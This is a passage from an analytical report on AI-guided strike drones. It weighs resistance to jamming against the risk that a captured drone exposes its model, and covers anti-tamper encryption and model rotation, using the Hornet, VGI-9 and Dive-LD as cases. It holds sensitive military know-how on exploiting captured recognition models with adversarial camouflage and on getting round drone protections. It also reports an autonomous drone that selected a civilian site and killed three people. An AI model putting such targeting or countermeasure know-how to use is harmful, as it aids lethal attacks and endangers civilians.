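Terminal guidance also seems fairly robust to capture when a pilot has already chosen the target. The drone only has to follow a truck for the last few hundred metres, not recognise it among other objects. Simple trackers such as the one on the earlier Molniya contain little trained recognition to attack. Smoke can break the lock whether or not a drone has been captured. The main new danger is that the captor could find a flaw in the tracking software, which the owner can repair if it finds out in time.

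Target recognition depends most on secrecy. In the digital experiments, someone with the weights can make an ordinary model nearly useless, and even the best hardened models lose about a fifth of their accuracy or more. Printed patterns have reduced accuracy much less so far, and an owner whose drones hit 40% of the time could reasonably expect to lose some of those hits, but not most, to a first round of countermeasures. That estimate is least reliable for a drone like the V2U, which searches for targets by itself. If paint deceived only the model, a pilot watching the same video could correct the mistake, but the later V2Us have no radio link to a pilot.

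## Onboard autonomy: resistance to jamming against exposure to capture

A drone that a pilot steers by radio for the whole flight carries no model for an enemy to capture, but a strong enough jammer can stop it. An autonomous drone keeps flying through the jamming, but it carries its model into enemy territory. Designers have to decide how much of the flying to hand over to the onboard computer, and each task they hand over adds to what an enemy can recover from a captured drone.

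Russian units jam drones in two main ways, according to CSIS. Portable jammers protect a valuable vehicle or position within about 200 to 300 metres, and larger equipment disrupts signals over a much wider area. A portable jammer cuts the link in the last seconds of the flight, when the pilot most needs the video feed. A drone that locks on to its target from 500 metres away is already steering itself when it comes within the portable jammer's range.

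Terminal guidance also helps with problems the enemy doesn't cause. Hills and buildings block the signal as a drone descends, and Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones. Even a working link can lag by two to three seconds, during which a truck at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres.

### The gain in successful strikes

In the best-known estimate of the benefit, CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the strike success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a force needs about 1.3 drones per successful strike instead of 6.7.

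CSIS got the figures from interviews. People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that they were correct, but CSIS cites no trial or count of flights. Some of the companies it interviewed sell guidance systems. The figures mainly describe the last part of the flight, after a pilot has picked the target, so they are not evidence about a drone like the V2U that searches by itself. A success means a hit within a "reasonable" distance of the aiming point, so a tank may survive a hit that counts as a success.

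The gain from AI guidance depends heavily on who would otherwise be flying. Frontline operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time. Guidance that succeeds 75% of the time multiplies the usual hit rate by about five, but only roughly doubles that of highly skilled pilots. Units may also have saved their few AI-guided drones for good targets and good weather, which would exaggerate the difference.

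A fair trial would need only about 30 flights of each kind, under the same jamming and against the same targets, to distinguish a 75% success rate from a skilled pilot's 40% by the usual statistical standards. Neither army has published such a trial.

Later reports are better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* relays a *Le Monde* report that The Fourth Law's guidance module can complete an attack after the drone loses its link. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, judges that such guidance has largely solved the jamming problem, first on FPV drones in 2025 and then on longer-range drones in 2026. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) cites analysts who identified 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, and finds that Russian jamming had not kept up with the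 new drones by mid-2026.

Dividing those 130 strikes by the number of drones launched gives a very poor guide to how often a Hornet hits. The only public launch figure, which Rozouvan reported for the Hornet, is more than 10,000 in three months, and it would give a success rate of about 4%. But most of those launches came in later months, and the strikes include only attacks on supply vehicles that outside analysts could identify.

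### What each control method exposes

| Control method | Effect of jamming the control link | What a captured drone can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Radio control all the way | Usually ends the attack | Radio settings and perhaps the launch point, but no model |
| Fibre-optic cable | None | Flight electronics, and a cable that leads back towards the crew |
| Radio control with terminal guidance | Prevents the pilot from finding a target, but does not stop an attack after lock-on | Tracking software and any model that supports it |
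| Navigation and target choice on board | None | The recognition model, the rules for attacking, maps and the route |

A fibre-optic drone unspools a hair-thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries the video and the pilot's commands. By this table it looks like the best choice, since radio jamming has no effect on it and it carries no model to capture. It could use AI without carrying a model, because a computer beside the pilot could analyse the video and send back steering commands.

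The cable can snag or break, its spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives or batteries, and most fibre-guided drones can fly tens of kilometres at best. A Hornet hunting supply trucks 150 km behind the front cannot use a cable. For short flights over open ground, however, fibre is a serious alternative to onboard autonomy, and an army worried about losing a particular model could keep that model on the ground and use it only with drones connected by cable.

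Radio control can also reveal how a drone's guidance system behaves without a crash, a risk avoided by a drone that transmits nothing. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes how Russian forces intercepted a Ukrainian drone's video feed and could watch the guidance system lock on and continue after the signal failed. The video showed them when the software takes over and how the drone behaves afterwards, but it did not give them the model.

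Terminal guidance needs much less on board than full autonomy does. The Institute for the Study of War says the typical system stores an image of a target and stays locked on while the target moves, but cannot determine by itself what is worth attacking. A captor learns how the tracker works but gets no list of targets. But the pilot still needs a link until lock-on, so wide-area jamming can stop the drone from reaching that point. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, says in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* that the AI handles the last 100 to 1,000 metres of the flight.

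Armies can mix these methods. According to Rozouvan, a Russian security source told the state news agency Tass in September 2026 that most Ukrainian drones striking Russia flew pre-programmed routes, but crews still controlled some of those sent against high-value targets. If that is right, Ukraine accepts the risk of jamming on some of the flights where a mistake would matter most.

### Carrying only what the owner can afford to lose

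Once designers have decided which tasks the drone will do on board, they can still limit the files it carries for those tasks. For each file, they can check whether the flight needs it and how much harm its capture would do. They should leave out any file the flight does not need. If the capture of a necessary file would be unacceptable, they should move the task that uses it off the drone.

A small model trained for one task gives a captor less to test against. A drone sent to hunt trucks on a highway does not need to recognise air defence systems. The Ukrainian company ZIR sells a module whose model distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. That is convenient for a crew that may meet any of them, but a captor can test camouflage for all of them on a single module. The Avengers, a team in Ukraine's Ministry of Defence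 that analyses drone footage, found small specialised models much more accurate than a single comprehensive one. Small models are also quicker to retrain.

**Open-source base models.** A developer who starts from a public network puts less proprietary work on the drone. But the enemy can study the same network in advance, so this choice protects the developer's investment better than it protects the drone from countermeasures.

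Ukraine trains models on government computers, which already keeps the battlefield footage off the drones. ZIR trained its model on open-source data, so a captor who could reconstruct the training images would mostly find ones that were already public.

A drone that carries map data for only one flight reveals less if it is captured than one that carries a map of the whole region. A strip 10 km wide along an 800 km route covers 8,000 square kilometres, which takes 8 gigabytes before compression at one pixel per square metre and one byte per pixel. A square map 800 km on each side would take 640 gigabytes. The strip reveals the route to a captor, but the stored waypoints would reveal it anyway. It leaves out the rest of the region and any sign of where other drones are going. A reusable drone needs more care than a one-way drone because it may also hold records of earlier flights.

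Even under the rule, a drone that chooses its own targets has to carry some description of them, as Ukrainian specialists found when they read the Molniya's code.

### An American drone in Iranian hands

On 8 September 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had captured an American underwater drone at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. It was a Dive-LD, a torpedo-shaped survey vehicle about 5.8 metres long, made by Anduril. It works for days without a pilot, so although it is not a weapon, its designers face the same question as weapon designers about what to put on board.

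DefenseScoop's *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’* quotes the official reply from Navy Captain Tim Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command. He said the vehicle was an older model that had malfunctioned more than a day earlier, and that it "neither collected sensitive data nor carried any classified sonar or radar equipment." That is narrower than calling the whole vehicle unclassified, because Hawkins did not mention the navigation software or any trained model.

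Software may be the more important loss. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, expected Iranian engineers to be able to copy the mechanical systems but noted that the software had built-in defences, according to Reuters' *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* (2026). By contrast, *Prize catch beneath the waves* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, suggested that the capture could expose navigation data and intelligence about the seabed. Both governments have an interest in their version. Hawkins said that the drone had been surveying regional waters in support of current operations, so it may well have held some record of where it had been. How sensitive that record is depends on how much Iran already knew about American survey routes.

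Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, defended the loss in a post, writing that the vehicle was designed for places where capture is an expected possibility and that it had worked in the region for thousands of hours over several months before Iran captured it (quoted in Binnie, *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV*). Trevithick (2026), in *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured*, considers the loss significant but also notes that the designers intended the vehicle for risky waters.

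Luckey's argument is sound if the vehicle contains only what its designers intended. A drone is worth its price if it does months of useful work and the enemy then recovers only a hull and some commercial electronics. But its loss is harder to accept than a strike drone's, because a Dive-LD cost about $2.5 million in 2024, as much as 200 to 500 Hornets, which by one estimate cost $5,000 to $12,000 each.

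The American reaction to the capture of its drones has changed since Iran took the RQ-170 and President Obama asked for it back. As late as 2022, the US Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter when an Iranian vessel tried to tow away a Saildrone, an unmanned surface vessel. The Dive-LD drifted for more than a day before its capture. That is consistent with the vehicle having little on board worth protecting, but also with the Navy not wanting to send a crew into the strait during a war.

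Judging by public evidence, the Dive-LD follows the rule of minimal content for its sensors, but the only public evidence about its software is Clark's assessment that it is hard to open.

### When capture would cancel the gain

Suppose that a remotely controlled drone succeeds at a rate r, and an autonomous one at a higher rate a until the enemy exploits a captured model. After that, the autonomous drone loses a share L of its successes. If a share f of the fleet flies before the countermeasure appears, the fleet's average success rate is

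a × [f + (1 − f)(1 − L)]

Autonomy stops paying when this average falls to r, which happens when

L = (1 − r/a) / (1 − f)

At the midpoints of the CSIS ranges, r is 15% and a is 75%. If the enemy has its countermeasure ready from the first launch, f is zero and the break-even loss is 80%, a fall in the success rate from 75% to 15%. The table adds two less favourable comparisons. Its last column uses f = 22%, the share from the earlier example, which assumed 10,000 drones, a 0.1% chance per launch of giving the model away and a 30-day delay.

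| Remote control | Autonomous | Break-even loss, immediate countermeasure | Break-even loss, 22% flown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 75% | 80% | None: autonomy wins even after a total loss |
| 40% (skilled pilots) | 75% | 47% | 60% |
| 40% (skilled pilots) | 50% | 20% | 26% |

The cost of the guidance hardly changes this. Adding a $100 module to a $500 FPV drone raises its price by a fifth and lowers the break-even loss in the top row from 80% to 76%.

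These thresholds are high compared with what printed patterns have achieved so far. In simulated tests on vehicles, the best all-purpose pattern defeated a model about 13% of the time, below even the 20% in the bottom row. An army with a captured model would probably do better, but to cancel the gain in the middle row it would have to defeat the guidance in nearly half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

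If a drone keeps its radio link, the pilot can switch off failing guidance and fly by hand, so capture cannot lower the success rate much below r, but the V2U does not have this fallback.

It would be hard to tell how much of a decline in effectiveness was due to capture, because air defences learn to shoot down a new drone even without reading its memory. Fire Point, a Ukrainian manufacturer, introduced its FP-1 long-range drone in late 2024, apparently to the surprise of Russian air defences. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* describes a long and steep decline in the drone's effectiveness, followed by signs of recovery. L should include only the extra decline that capture causes, and a commander who blames the whole decline on the lost model will give up on autonomy too early.

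The Hornet is a rough real example. By May 2026, Russian forces had captured one and taken it apart but had not obtained its software, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. About seven months later, the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin claimed to have run simulated missions on a Hornet's computer. He also said that his engineers had accessed the drone's protocols and data libraries, Vesti reports. Ukraine had used the Hornet since spring 2025, so if both accounts are right, Ukraine used it for at least a year, and perhaps more than a year and a half, before Russia could study its behaviour properly. At the summer's rate, Ukraine would have launched more than 20,000 Hornets between the two reports.

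This calculation covers countermeasures but not copying. Suppose Russia would need 12 months to develop equal guidance of its own but can field a copy of Ukraine's after three. Over those 12 months, Ukraine has the guidance for all 12 and Russia for nine. If it adds the same number of hits per drone for both sides, Ukraine comes out ahead only if Russia launches fewer than 12/9, or about 1.33, times as many drones a month. An enemy that launched twice as many would gain more hits from the copy than Ukraine gained from the original.

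That result assumes that the enemy is a year behind. Russia already builds drones that lock on to targets, and it uses the same publicly available detection models as Ukraine. If Russia needed only four months to catch up by itself, having a copy after three months would save it only one month, and Ukraine would still gain unless Russia launched more than four times as many drones. The risk of copying is therefore a strong reason to hold back a model far ahead of the enemy's, but a weak one for holding back an ordinary tracker.

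### Model size and the task

One objection to the minimal-content rule is that it suits only today's simple drones. As drones take on more of the mission, they may need larger models, which cost more to develop and are worth more to a captor. The rule would then forbid the drones that best resist jamming.

So far the task has mattered more than the state of the technology. Following a truck that a pilot has chosen takes a small model or none, and recognising one of a dozen kinds of vehicle takes a small detector. Neither task needs a model that can hold a conversation or plan a campaign. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, describes the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia as the product of a country that struggles in the wider AI race. Russia could build it because choosing a propane tank from a camera image does not require a leading AI company.

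Russian descriptions of the Hornet suggest the same, though they are weak evidence. In October 2026, Kuzyakin dismissed talk of "smart AI", saying that the drone uses preset algorithms for navigation and object recognition (Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026)). He has reason to belittle an enemy weapon, and his description could also fit a trained detector, which is a fixed algorithm once its weights are frozen. Life.ru's *В американских дронах Hornet нашли смартфонные чипы* (2026) reports that the onboard computer uses a type of chip found in most modern smartphones. Such a chip can't run the largest models, but a recent one can run networks far bigger than a truck detector.

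The objection is stronger for judgement than for recognition. The Molniya's software apparently recognised propane tanks at a petrol station, and three civilians died. A drone would need much more than a list of shapes to decide whether such a place is a lawful target and whether people nearby make the attack unacceptable. A developer who wanted a drone to make that decision alone would tend to choose a larger, more general model, which a captor could use for many purposes besides flying drones.

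Ukraine's official practice avoids this by having a person decide whether to attack. With terminal guidance, the pilot can decide from a kilometre away, outside the range of a portable jammer, and the drone needs only enough software to follow the target. Wide-area jamming can still prevent the pilot from seeing the target. An army then has to choose between losing some attacks and trusting a small model with a decision it cannot make well.

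Size is also a poor measure of a model's value. A 4-megabyte detector may contain what was learned from years of combat footage that no other country could collect. A small model can do less for a captor, but designers still have to judge how valuable its training would be.

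## Encryption, access codes and erasure on the weapon

Designers who have cut a drone's files to the minimum can still make the remaining ones hard for a captor to use. Engineers call such measures anti-tamper. DoD's *What Is Anti Tamper* gives the official American definition, which covers work that prevents or delays the exploitation of a weapon's critical information. In practice, anti-tamper mostly delays it. The *anti-tamper* glossary entry from NIST, the American standards institute, lists three harms that the delay should hinder: countermeasures, unintended technology transfer and alteration of the weapon. Alteration matters for drones because an enemy that can load its own software onto captured ones can use them against the side that lost them.

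Delaying access does more to protect a model than it does to protect most hardware, because opening the computer may be the slowest step in copying a model. A month of protection can therefore delay the copy by about a month.

A developer can estimate what that month is worth. At last summer's rate, Ukraine launched about 110 Hornets a day, so a 30-day delay would cover 3,300 launches, a third of a fleet of 10,000. If the enemy's countermeasure would reduce the drones' hits by a quarter, the delay saves as many hits as about 825 extra drones would score, or 8% of the fleet. At $5,000 a drone, protection that delays the countermeasure by a month is therefore worth up to about $400 per drone.

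American weapons programmes have struggled with an earlier step, deciding what to protect. In 1999 the Pentagon ordered the armed services to apply anti-tamper techniques to critical technologies. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in 2004 that programme managers had difficulty identifying these technologies because the definition was subjective. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) noted that the enemy may get a weapon through export, theft, combat or a routine mission. The choice is easier for a cheap drone built from commercial parts, because little besides the model's weights and the code around them is worth protecting for long.

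### Four kinds of protection

| Measure | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Files on a computer that is switched off | The readable copy in memory while the drone flies |
| Verified start-up | The software, against alteration | Anything the captor only wants to read |
| Access code | The targeting function, against use by a captor | Files that the developer has not also encrypted |
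| Erasure on loss | Whatever the drone deletes in time | Everything, if the drone fails to detect that it is lost |

Encrypted storage defeated the laboratory that studied damaged drones, but the researchers there did not have the keys.

With verified start-up, also called secure boot, the computer checks a digital signature on each program before running it. The developer signs each program with a private key, which it keeps at its own facilities. The drone carries only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. A captor who reads the public key learns nothing useful, so the developer can put the same one on thousands of drones. Of the four measures, secure boot fits Kerckhoffs's principle most easily, but it does not hide the model's weights.

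Erasure is popular with companies that sell drone electronics. Mercury Systems' *Protecting Drones In the Event of Compromise or Capture* (2026) recommends designing drones on the assumption that capture is inevitable, with encrypted storage, rapid erasure and secure boot. Defense Advancement's *Safeguarding Mission Critical UAV Data Using VECTOR Autopilot Memory Erasure* describes an autopilot that lets its owner choose what it deletes, and warns that an intercepted drone may reveal its origin, flight path and mission objectives.

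A drone with encrypted storage needs to erase only the encryption key. Overwriting a 128-gigabyte drive at 200 megabytes a second takes almost 11 minutes, but destroying the only copy of a 16-byte key makes the whole drive unreadable at once.

Deciding when to erase is harder. A drone diving at a truck and a drone falling into a field may produce similar sensor readings, and a crash can cut the power before the software reacts. In the earlier example, with 10,000 launches and a 0.1% chance of capture from each, the enemy was almost certain to get the model. If erasure prevents nine captures in ten, the chance of at least one is still 63%. If it prevents 99 in 100, the chance falls to 9.5%. If the trigger also fires by mistake on 1% of flights, the owner would lose 100 working drones. That loss may be acceptable to protect a valuable model but not an ordinary tracker.

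### The key on the captured device

A drone without a radio link must decrypt its model on its own, so it takes off with the key on board. A NATO paper on device security assumes that anyone who takes over a device also gets the keys stored on it. An enemy who captures the drone may therefore get both the encrypted model and its key.

The simplest arrangement is to store the key permanently on the drone, preferably in a chip designed to resist inspection. Such a chip can make the drone much harder to break into, but the captor can take as long as it likes and practise on several captured drones.

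Even if every drone in a series has its own key, an enemy who opens one drone gets the model, because all of them carry the same weights. Separate keys do protect the mission data on the other drones, just as they protect other users' messages in a radio network when the enemy gets one user's key.

Alternatively, the crew can supply the key at launch, and the drone can hold it only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. If a soldier then finds the drone with a dead battery, it contains an encrypted file but no key. Drones in a depot or on a lorry have never had the key, so this method also protects their models against theft or a sudden enemy advance. It is close to Kerckhoffs's recommendation that officers memorise their keys.

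But it has three costs:

- A drone that lands intact still has the key in memory until its battery runs out or its software shuts it down.
- A brief loss of power in flight leaves the drone without its model. A drone with a permanently stored key could restart.
- The crew now has a secret to guard near the front, and an enemy who captures the crew's tablet may get the key along with it.

The first drawback is probably the easiest to reduce, since a one-way drone has no reason to keep its computer running long after the planned end of its flight. If the key were sent by radio during the flight, the drone would not have to carry it at take-off, but an enemy could jam the signal, and onboard autonomy was meant to let the drone work despite jamming.

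### The VGI-9 and its PIN

The VGI-9, a Ukrainian targeting system that lets an FPV drone hit vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h, requires a PIN before each mission. According to CSIS, an enemy who captures the drone without the code cannot use the targeting function.

The PIN therefore protects against reuse, but whether it also protects the model depends on how the software uses it. In a simple design, the software checks the PIN against a stored value and then switches targeting on, but the weights are left unencrypted. In a stronger design, the drone needs the PIN to decrypt the weights, so the stored file is unreadable without it. CSIS does not specify which design the VGI-9 uses. PIN length matters in the stronger design because a four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, vastly fewer than a 128-bit key.

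UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* lists "cryptographic protection" among the features of The Fourth Law's guidance module. The phrase could refer to encrypted weights, signed software or both.

An access code can deny the captor a running copy on which to test netting and decoys, which encrypted storage alone cannot do. By the earlier figures for the hardened ResNet-50, unbroken encryption would cut the attacker's success rate from 44% to 16%, and adding an unbroken access code would cut it to 3%. For a developer who worries more about countermeasures than copying, a well-designed access code may be the better choice.

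### Does encryption slow copying?

The main public evidence that encryption on Ukrainian drones works is a CSIS finding that an enemy needs much longer to copy encrypted software than hardware. This evidence is thin. Like the strike rates, it comes from interviews, some of them with companies that sell the software. CSIS gives no figure for the delay and no example of a Russian laboratory that tried to open a module and failed.

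The finding is still plausible. An engineer can begin copying an airframe by taking it apart and identifying its components, but an encrypted file offers no such starting point. Russia's slower progress on software may have other causes, such as a shortage of labelled footage or engineers. Russia has also since fielded its own AI-guided drones, apparently by building on public models. Encryption cannot prevent an enemy from developing the same capability independently.

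A defence ministry could get better evidence without much difficulty. Safes are rated by how many minutes they resist a burglar with tools, and the ministry could test its drones in a similar way. It could give a dozen finished drones to its own laboratory, with full documentation of the protection but no keys, and record how long the laboratory takes to read the weights. The enemy might be faster or slower, but the ministry would have an estimate to use in planning.

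### Obscurity or a sound use of a key

Encryption on a captured weapon can amount to security through obscurity, depending on where the key is when the enemy arrives. If the crew supplied the key at launch and the drone has since lost power, the enemy can know everything else about the system and still be unable to read the weights. If the key is in ordinary storage on the drone and the developer is relying on nobody finding it, the protection is only obscurity, as with DVDs, which also carry their own key.

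A tamper-resistant chip protects the key inside it by making the key difficult to extract. An enemy who knows exactly how the chip works may still need skilled people, equipment and spare specimens to get the key out. Publishing the design would therefore not defeat the protection, but enough effort might. Carlini and colleagues require that an attacker be unable to extract the secret, and the chip meets that requirement only for a time.

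CSIS does not say where Ukrainian developers keep their keys, so its finding does not show which kind of protection they have. Either kind can produce a useful delay. Developers can plan on the model staying secret only if the key is not on the captured drone, and even then they have to consider drones that land with the power on.

### The Hornet, May to December 2026

The Hornet, a fixed-wing drone weighing about 15 kg, is the closest thing to a public test of these protections. In May 2026, Euromaidan Press carried a report from the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express that Russia had the drone's hardware but not its software. The claim about the software is weaker than the claim about the hardware, because a Ukrainian outlet cannot easily know what a Russian laboratory has read.

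Over the following months, Dmitry Kuzyakin, who heads design at a Russian drone centre, described the Hornet in growing detail. According to Lenta.ru, he wrote in *Izvestia* in June that Russian jamming did not affect it because it used optical odometry. This method compares successive camera images of the ground to estimate how far a drone has moved. In October he said that the drone has its starting point and the direction and distance to fly, but not its coordinates. In the account Lenta.ru published, it flies to a road, turns along it as its map prescribes, and only then starts looking for the types of object in its database.

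Kuzyakin could have worked this out from flight paths, the camera and whatever map files his engineers could read. He may also have had some access to the software already.

On 1 December the manufacturer NPO Kilowatt told the state news agency TASS that a jammer called "Antihornet" had reached the front (Lenta.ru carried the report). Ukrainian crews have reportedly added Starlink terminals and radio modems to some Hornets, and operators could jam those links without knowing anything about the model. The announcement is therefore not evidence that Russia had opened the software, nor does it establish that the jammer works.

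Five days later, Kuzyakin claimed in an interview with TASS to have run the Hornet's computer in simulation. According to Vesti, the engineers had the drone find and destroy simulated targets until they fully understood how it worked. If he is right, Russia has at least a model it can run. The data libraries he mentioned could include the weights, but they could equally be maps or ordinary program files.

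Kuzyakin is an interested source. He told TASS that studying foreign technology is an important part of work on Russia's own highly autonomous drones, Life.ru reports, so the claim advertises his centre's work. The military commentator Yuri Knutov predicted the same day that the break-in would let Russia copy American technology, according to Lenta.ru, but he did not independently confirm it had happened. The timing of the announcement is also a little odd, because a team that had found a serious weakness would normally want to hide it from the drone's owner. Perhaps the team overstated its success, Russia had already got what it wanted from the drone, or the publicity seemed more valuable than secrecy.

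The two reports came out about seven months apart, but that gap does not measure how long the Hornet's protection lasted, because the publication dates do not show when Russia first had an intact computer or first read the software. The protection may have lasted as long as 18 months if Russia recovered a working computer in June 2025, or a few weeks at most if it recovered its first one in November 2026. Russia may also have opened the software before May without disclosing it.

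The dates also don't isolate the effect of encryption. None of these accounts establishes that the Hornet's storage was encrypted, or where any key was kept. Burnt boards, a small team or other priorities could explain the delay. Ukrainian specialists read the unencrypted Molniya's code sooner, which is consistent with encryption helping, but the comparison is weak because the two drones were different and were studied by different countries.

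Physical evidence would be more informative than another interview. Ukrainian investigators might find the Hornet's weights in a downed Russian drone, or Hornets might start missing vehicles with a particular paint pattern while hitting others. Either sign could take months to appear, so the Hornet's developer cannot wait for them and would be prudent to assume that Russia can now run whatever version of the software was on the captured drone.

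## Replacing models faster than an enemy can exploit them

Even if Russia can run the software from a captured Hornet, it has only the version that was on that drone. The developer can make that version less useful by putting a new model on every drone that has not yet flown. Model rotation means doing this on a schedule, whether or not the owner knows of a capture. The schedule matters because an army that loses a drone seldom finds out what the enemy has read from it.

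Drone units already make several other kinds of update, which do different jobs:

| Update | Usual reason | Effect on the value of a captured model |
|---|---|---|
| New radio frequencies | Jamming | None |
| Software patch | A fault in the code around the model | None, unless the enemy was exploiting that fault |
| Retraining for accuracy | New vehicles, seasons, decoys or camouflage | Some, if the new model differs enough |
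| Model rotation | A possible capture | Should make the enemy's findings out of date |

Frequency changes are the best documented. In 2023 FPV drones mostly used two radio bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they were using frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on 38 interviews. A jamming crew can find a new frequency by listening for it, but an enemy must capture another drone or steal the file to get a model's new weights.

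Rotation also does nothing about countermeasures that never involved the model, such as radar, which can detect an airframe whichever model it carries. A Russian artillery commander said in June 2026 that radar could detect the Hornet and jamming could suppress it, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta.

Retraining for accuracy is the closest practice to rotation. Its aim is a new model that recognises everything the old one did and a little more, with as little other change in behaviour as possible, but a developer who is worried about capture also wants the new model to make different mistakes.

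Ukraine retrains its models often, but the main public accounts do not give capture as a reason. CSIS attributes the retraining to decoys and camouflage, and presents encryption as the answer to reverse engineering. Euromaidan Press reports that the Russians have painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes, which experts believe are meant to confuse recognition models, but they could have adopted this tactic without capturing a drone. Retraining may still give Ukraine some of the benefit of rotation as a side effect, since each new version that reaches the crews leaves captured versions further out of date.

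### The Ukrainian update cycle

The cycle starts with combat footage. More than 9,000 Ukrainian drones collect many terabytes of it a day (Euromaidan Press, *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*). Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, puts the archive at more than two million hours. Much of the video passes through DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system, where software analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of enemy targets in real time (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*).

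People then have to label the footage, and they label far less than is collected. A developer who makes drone AI for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that labelling data, cleaning it and training models are always the most expensive and time-consuming parts of the work. The ministry's dataset contains about 5 million labelled frames, as many as in 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second. This comparison exaggerates the shortage, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and don't all need labels. The ministry's Avengers team keeps a separate validation set for testing models, with pictures of tanks in different colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets.

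Training takes place on a government platform called Avengers Labs. A manufacturer can ask for footage that matches its drone's camera, resolution and flight altitude. It submits its training code, which the platform runs. A ministry official explains in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers cannot copy the data.

On 12 March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could use the platform too (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*). Britain signed an access agreement on 24 August and expected to be the first foreign partner to gain access (UK government, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*). A month later its defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects. Ukraine anonymises the data and delays their release to protect troops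 who are still fighting (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). If that delay were a month, even a newly trained model would rely on battlefield data at least a month old.

A second platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, serves more than 100 Ukrainian companies, and interceptor drones are one of its main uses (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*). Interceptors that stay over friendly territory need frequent retraining when Russia changes its drones, but their developers have little reason to replace models to guard against capture.

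Installation is the least documented step. The Fourth Law's guidance module supports updates by radio, according to Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding*. The defence company Helsing makes a similar claim for its HX-2 strike drone in The War Zone's *AI-enabled HX-2 kamikaze drones now in production for Ukraine*, though it is unclear whether the HX-2 can receive an update in flight. Both claims describe what the equipment can do, not how often crews install new models.

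Drones then fly with the new model, and the video from their missions goes back into the archive. A drone without a radio link sends nothing back, so its developer learns about a miss only if another drone filmed it.

The retraining cycle could miss tricks that an enemy develops using a captured model. According to CSIS, DELTA's software ranks live video by how much is happening in it and gives low priority to flights over relatively empty fields. If the same ranking influences which footage people label, a paint pattern that hides trucks from the model could make a field look empty and keep those trucks out of the next training set. Scheduled rotation helps here because the developer does not have to notice the trick before replacing the model. But the replacement has to be meaningfully different from the old model, and having people check random samples of "empty" footage would help with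 that.

### How quickly Ukraine updates

The clearest published figure for how quickly a model can be replaced comes from Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for incoming drones and missiles. Each station costs around $500, and together they cover about 20,000 square kilometres. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to record enough of its sound to train the recognition model. The team then updates all the stations remotely.

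That week covers only collecting data, so the whole update takes longer. Zvook also has an easier job than a drone developer because its stations are on Ukrainian territory, have a working data link, and make new recordings when the enemy flies past.

Neither CSIS nor the ministry says how often the models on strike drones are replaced, and several related figures measure other things. According to C-UAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three-year drone technology pact*, drone designs change every six weeks, but a new design may keep the old model. Molloy describes innovation cycles measured in weeks, but these include changes to radios, airframes and tactics. The Ukrainian company ZIR takes from several weeks to a month to fit its guidance kit to a new type of drone, and much of that time goes to wiring and adjustment. These figures are consistent with a new recognition model every month or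 two, but also with a much slower pace.

Either army could measure how often the other replaces its models by comparing the weights from drones that fell on different dates. If the weights were identical over six months, the owner would not be replacing its models.

### The timing

Suppose the owner uses a model for R days before replacing it. The enemy captures it on day c and needs another E days, the exploitation time, to field a countermeasure. The countermeasure then works against the current model for

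exposure = max(0, R − c − E) days

With R = 90, c = 10 and E = 45, the exposure is 35 days. With R = 30, the result is −25, so the exposure is zero because the owner replaces the model 25 days before the countermeasure is ready.

A capture around day 10 is realistic for a drone that flies in large numbers. At 110 launches a day, roughly the Hornet's rate last summer, and a 0.1% chance of capture per launch, the enemy captures a model about once every nine days.

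The owner will rarely know when a model was captured, but can plan without knowing. If the owner replaces models at intervals no longer than the time an enemy needs to exploit one, the exposure is zero even when the enemy captures a model on its first day in service. That time is hard to estimate, because the exploitation times for captured hardware are far too long to use for a model.

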